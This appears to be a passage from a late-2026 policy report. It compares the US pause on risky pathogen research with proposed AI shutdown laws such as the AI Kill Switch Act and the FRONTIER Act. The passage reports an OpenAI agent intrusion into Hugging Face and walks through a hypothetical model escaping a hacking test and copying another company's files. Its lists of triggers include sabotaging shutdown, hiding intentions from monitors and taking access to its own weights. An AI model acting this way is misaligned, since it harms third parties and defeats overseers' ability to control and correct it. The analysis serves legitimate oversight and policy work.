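In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy that would have required special review for more studies (Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)). Universities spent a year preparing for it. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). He also told them to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

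The NIH gave institutions until 30 June to review their projects and report any that qualified, according to Elliott (2025). The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. If that is right, the suspension covered a lot of research that was very unlikely to start a pandemic.

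Trump's order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took 441. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that would, for example, make a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, if the research could have serious consequences for society. It applies to all germs and biological toxins, not to a list of viruses. An independent review body must examine borderline projects before an agency can fund them. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding.

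The NIH's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition of such research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who favours strict controls, thought officials could apply the wording too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

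The projects that researchers flagged in 2025 stay paused until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The NIH expected the guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, but another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Agencies appear to have issued no guidance by early December, so some scientists have been waiting about a year and a half.

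### Why private laboratories could carry on

The government can stop funding an experiment without a special law, but it generally needs one to forbid an experiment that someone else is funding. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer listed germs and toxins. When the government paused funding in 2014, it therefore only asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. In 2017 Lipsitch was still arguing that the restriction should cover privately funded work.

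The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. In May 2025, Trump had ordered a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the law. More than a year later, the policy left the matter to a working group that would "explore" the options.

Funding conditions can still affect some privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life-science money must now check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions and report dangerous projects to its main federal funder, even if a company or charity pays for them. Its grant terms make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so a false assurance could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law the Justice Department had used over Gelsinger's clinical trial. A company that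 takes no federal money has no such duties. The policy "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar checks, and failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds.

The same approach would do little to restrain frontier AI developers, who fund training with money from investors and customers. A freeze on federal AI grants would mainly affect universities, including groups that study safety, while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on. The government could instead make its contracts conditional on how a company runs all its tests, much as the 2026 policy covers all the life-science research at a funded university. That might work with a company that depends on government customers, but an AI company may refuse the money, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

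A clinical hold would suit an AI laboratory better. It applies regardless of who funds the research, and it stops an experiment before there is a product to sell. The FDA's reasoning about the other seven applications would also apply, because a laboratory may run many tests with the same staff and containment system. If containment fails in one test, the others are suspect. However, the FDA could halt eight programmes in one letter because it had required the institute to file an application for each. A government would likewise need to know which tests an AI laboratory was running before it could put them on hold.

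AI could also weaken the virus rules. The 2014 pause exempted computer modelling. The 2026 policy also allows purely computational research, even the design of new germs, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. The ban applies once a federally funded project plans to make such a design in the laboratory. Officials will monitor the use of AI in biology rather than refuse to fund it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

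### Whether pauses drive research elsewhere

These two cases provide little evidence for the common objection that halting research will move the work to another country or funder. In the best-documented example, the laboratory of Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, waited three years for American money instead of doing its planned bird-flu experiments without it. Reviewers had approved his proposals before the 2014 pause put them on hold, and when the pause ended, he told reporters that he hoped to resubmit them.

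One scientist's plans are not enough to answer the question. Nobody appears to have tracked what happened to the 11 projects that got no exemption, and privately funded work would have been hard to count because it did not have to be reported. Wilson did not move abroad either, but he had a university post and a laboratory he was free to keep using.

The objection that a halt drives work abroad is stronger for AI. The United States was funding much of the world's research on these viruses, so its pause also affected laboratories overseas. It does not fund frontier AI in China, and a company with private money and data centres in several countries has less need to wait out a pause than a grant-funded laboratory. Even so, an American halt that failed to stop Chinese developers would not necessarily drive American work to China.

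### Whether pauses produce better rules

Defenders of a pause often argue that it gives officials time to write better rules. After Gelsinger's death, the University of Pennsylvania made training compulsory for everyone running clinical research and set up an office to monitor risky studies. Children's National Medical Center increased its ethics board's staff from two to five. The FDA inspected more gene-therapy trials. The hold was only one cause of these improvements, along with the lawsuit, the fraud investigation and the publicity.

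The virus pauses have a weaker record. The first pause produced a review process that the NIH's director considered a minor change, and it left open how scientists should publish dangerous findings, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The Biden administration wrote its broader 2024 policy without pausing any research. The second pause has led to much stricter rules, but even some supporters of regulation find them vague.

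Part of the difference is who had to act before work could resume. The institute had to correct its own failures to end the clinical hold, so it had a strong reason to hurry. Virologists had to wait for officials to write a policy before the funding pauses could end, and the officials lost little by missing their deadlines. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September 2026 pause. For an AI laboratory, the FDA's approach looks the most useful. The company makes the repairs, and an authority that does not profit from the restart decides whether they are good enough.

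## Laws proposed and passed for the next AI incident

In early December 2026 no federal official could halt work on a frontier model the way the FDA had halted the gene-therapy trials, but several bills in Congress would create that power. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would let the government order a company to slow down or switch off a model, but it exempts tests, so it might not have applied to that intrusion.

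### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would give an emergency shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

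The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers companies that offer others an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

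The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses):

- A system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
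- A system hid an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- A system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only one of the four requires any harm. Read literally, the last could cover a trivial malfunction, though the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But the secretary can use this power only after finding that an incident has already occurred, so officials probably could not have used it against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, when they were worried about what people might do with a jailbreak.

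Companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. Before imposing either fine, the department would have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard.

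### An escape from a test, step by step

Suppose a developer earned $2 billion last year from a model it sells online, and has spent $300 million on computing power for a new, unreleased model. On 1 March, during a hacking test, the new model gets onto the internet and copies files from an outside company. The developer's staff find out on 4 March.

The developer would probably be a covered company because of the model it already sells. The new model also passes the $100 million test, and the definition of a covered system does not require that the system be released. But the revenue test refers to "such technology", so the developer could argue that the bill covers only systems it offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

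The harder question is whether the break-in happened outside structured testing. If it didn't, the developer has no duty to report it and the secretary has no power to act. The government could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the model had left. The developer could reply that the test was still running, and that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments. The European Commission faces much the same dispute over the research exemption in the EU's AI Act.

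If the government is right, the developer must report to the department by 19 March, 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The bill does not specify whose awareness counts, or whether noticing unexplained warning signs is enough, like those OpenAI's staff saw for weeks before the July intrusion. It also does not require anyone to notify the company whose files the model copied.

The secretary has no deadline for deciding what to do and need not wait for the report. If the secretary orders the developer at noon on 20 March to shut down the new model, the developer must do so as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must then check this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and the secretary must also report to Congress, but neither has a deadline.

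The developer has until noon on 22 March to ask the secretary to reconsider. If it asks at the last moment, the secretary has until 27 March to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington until 19 May. Asking the secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the bill does not mention suspending it during the court case.

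The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them. If the developer finishes its repairs in June, both deadlines for challenging the order will have passed, and the developer will have no formal way to ask for it to be lifted. The bill also doesn't mention training. A secretary could argue that shutting down a model includes ending its training, but an order about one model would not clearly stop the developer from running the same test on its successor.

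The exemption for tests has a sensible purpose, since developers provoke bad behaviour in order to find it and might look less hard if every discovery could lead to a federal order. The version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters almost certainly didn't have that case in mind. But the sponsors then used the intrusion to promote the bill without fixing the exemption. They could limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

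### Four other federal proposals

Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give the government information but apparently no power to stop a model. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would designate the models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, or until 11 March in the example. Reportable incidents include attempts to evade human oversight and the discovery that a model could help attack critical infrastructure. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

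The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would cover the escape more clearly. As introduced in July, it would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It counts any loss of control as such an incident, even if no one is hurt. Its exemption for tests applies only to deception in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. If the staff understood on 4 March what had happened, the developer in the example would have to report by 7 March.

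The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. One theft of files does not meet that standard. The secretary would have to argue that a model able to break into one company could soon do something far worse, which might be true but would be hard to prove.

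This bill would protect developers much better than Lieu's would. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to give its reasons and the conditions for ending it. At a hearing, the burden of proof would fall on the secretary, not the company. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

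The same provision would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to improvise with export law, as the Commerce Department did in June. The department could, however, cite concerns about foreign military intelligence instead.

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a company's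 models gain new abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | An unreleased model that escapes from a test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | Coverage doubtful | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
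| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody | Report within seven days, if Commerce has designated the model | Introduced by early August |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Report within 72 hours; order only if the danger is extreme | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is revising it |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator, by refusing approval for release | Approval would come after the tests | Announced by Schiff on 3 December |
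| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking a release or ordering an emergency halt | Evaluators already inside the company might notice | Discussion draft |

None of the five had a clear path to becoming law in 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not endorsed her changes. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

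Democrats will be stronger by then. Lau and colleagues report that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. But those majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has shown little interest in binding rules. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His administration has instead continued to press companies directly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on AI gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

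Schiff thinks such arrangements cannot last, because a company that takes expensive precautions falls behind competitors that do not (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups likewise asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

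### State reporting laws and California's order

Three states already have laws on frontier models. One of them, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It would probably not require the developer in the example to report anything, because nobody was hurt, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois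 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of acting during an incident, but only if the law's definition covers that kind of incident.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, moved to address that gap in September. He ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should cover a wider range of loss-of-control events. Asianet Newsable reported that they also had to consider three new requirements for frontier developers:

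- an emergency "kill switch" that outsiders test on an ongoing basis;
- independent auditors based in the laboratories;
- outside verification of the safety documents that companies file.

The order imposed none of these, and the legislature would have to change the law first. Newsom also set deadlines for implementing two new statutes. The state must publish its criteria for approving independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on a register of AI auditors by 1 December 2027. Requiring auditors in every laboratory before then would be difficult, since the state would not yet have a settled way to tell which auditors were qualified and independent.

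Congress could still block some of this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. That would block most of what Newsom asked about, though perhaps not the kill switch. Trahan's revision would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would also keep them in place, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift.

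### Objections to an emergency shutdown power

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory shutdown mechanism is a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls while giving the government access to them. Within a year, researchers found a serious flaw in that access system. An attacker who took over a kill switch could cut off a service that banks or power companies relied on, but could not read anyone's messages.

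The bill requires companies to be able to stop their own systems but does not give the government its own switch, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Companies that run models on their own servers can already stop them. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without any such law. The risk would be greater if the department's rules required every company to use the same remote mechanism, or to build one into software on customers' premises. Rules could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown and outsiders to test the mechanism, as California is considering.

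A shutdown order also cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, doubts that anyone could shut down a system that had truly escaped its developer's constraints. This limits what an order can do, especially for open-weight models. Lieu has defended the bill by pointing to closed models, which he says are already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Developers usually control the servers that run closed models, so an order can work if it comes early enough. The bill helps a little with timing, because a model's unauthorised access to its own weights can justify an order before any copy leaves the developer's servers.

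Hospitals and utilities may depend on the model that officials want to stop. Senator Rand Paul raised this problem on 16 September, when he blocked a quick vote on a different bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. That bill would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Businesses that depend on a model might need a second one ready to take over at once, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

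Lieu's revenue threshold would exempt an ordinary medical practice from having to build anything, but the practice could still lose a service it uses. The department would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and the option of moving customers to an earlier version is sensible. However, the bill's emergency-order provisions do not require the secretary to check for a backup before shutting down a model or to give hospitals a minimum period of notice, and they provide no compensation. Congress could require large developers to keep an older model available for essential services, much as Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, although this would not help if the older model had the same defect.

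The objection about favouritism is harder to answer, given the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. Lieu's bill defines an incident broadly, sets no standard for lifting an order and would let officials redefine each year who is covered. If an incident had occurred and the measure was proportionate, officials could tell a company to cut off particular accounts that they believed might break its terms of service. The CyberScoop piece also argues that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of danger, and that using them could leave a small company's risky agents outside the law while its larger competitors faced orders.

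Supporters can reply that officials already restrict companies without such a law, and with fewer limits. The Commerce Department did so in June and never had to defend its reading of export law to a judge. A statute with a written standard and a way to challenge orders in court would be an improvement. But most of the protections against favouritism are in the FRONTIER Act, not the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to publish their reasons, prove them at a hearing and renew the order after 90 days, which would make it much harder to punish a company for its politics. Lieu could copy those terms without weakening the power to act on the first day.

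### Building capacity before a crisis

The value of a power to shut down a model depends on the judgement of whoever uses it. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, set out an approach they call "radical optionality". They argue that, because AI may transform society within a decade and its future abilities are deeply uncertain, governments should quickly build the ability to regulate well, without yet fixing detailed rules that may turn out to be wrong.

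They think the most important step is to hire people who understand the technology. They want an American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute, with enough money to test models, set standards and write security requirements for companies that sell to the government. They also want democracies to set up channels for sharing information before the need is urgent. They oppose a broad ban on state laws while no federal system exists.

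This approach avoids leaving safety to the market, where the government may know too little to act when something goes wrong. It also avoids writing strict rules so early that the government may lack the experts to enforce them, which the paper criticizes Europe for doing. But expertise alone does not stop a dangerous test. Even if CAISI's staff had fully understood OpenAI's July intrusion, they would have had no authority to end it. Capacity also takes years to build, and a new administration can dismantle it.

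The Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness. It would require CISA to decide whether a model had hidden an intention from its monitors, which is difficult even for the model's developer, but it provides no money for staff to do so. The SAFE draft would provide both the power and the evaluators, but the power might come first. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the evaluators are among the later measures, the officials issuing the first emergency orders would still rely on the company to explain what its model had done.
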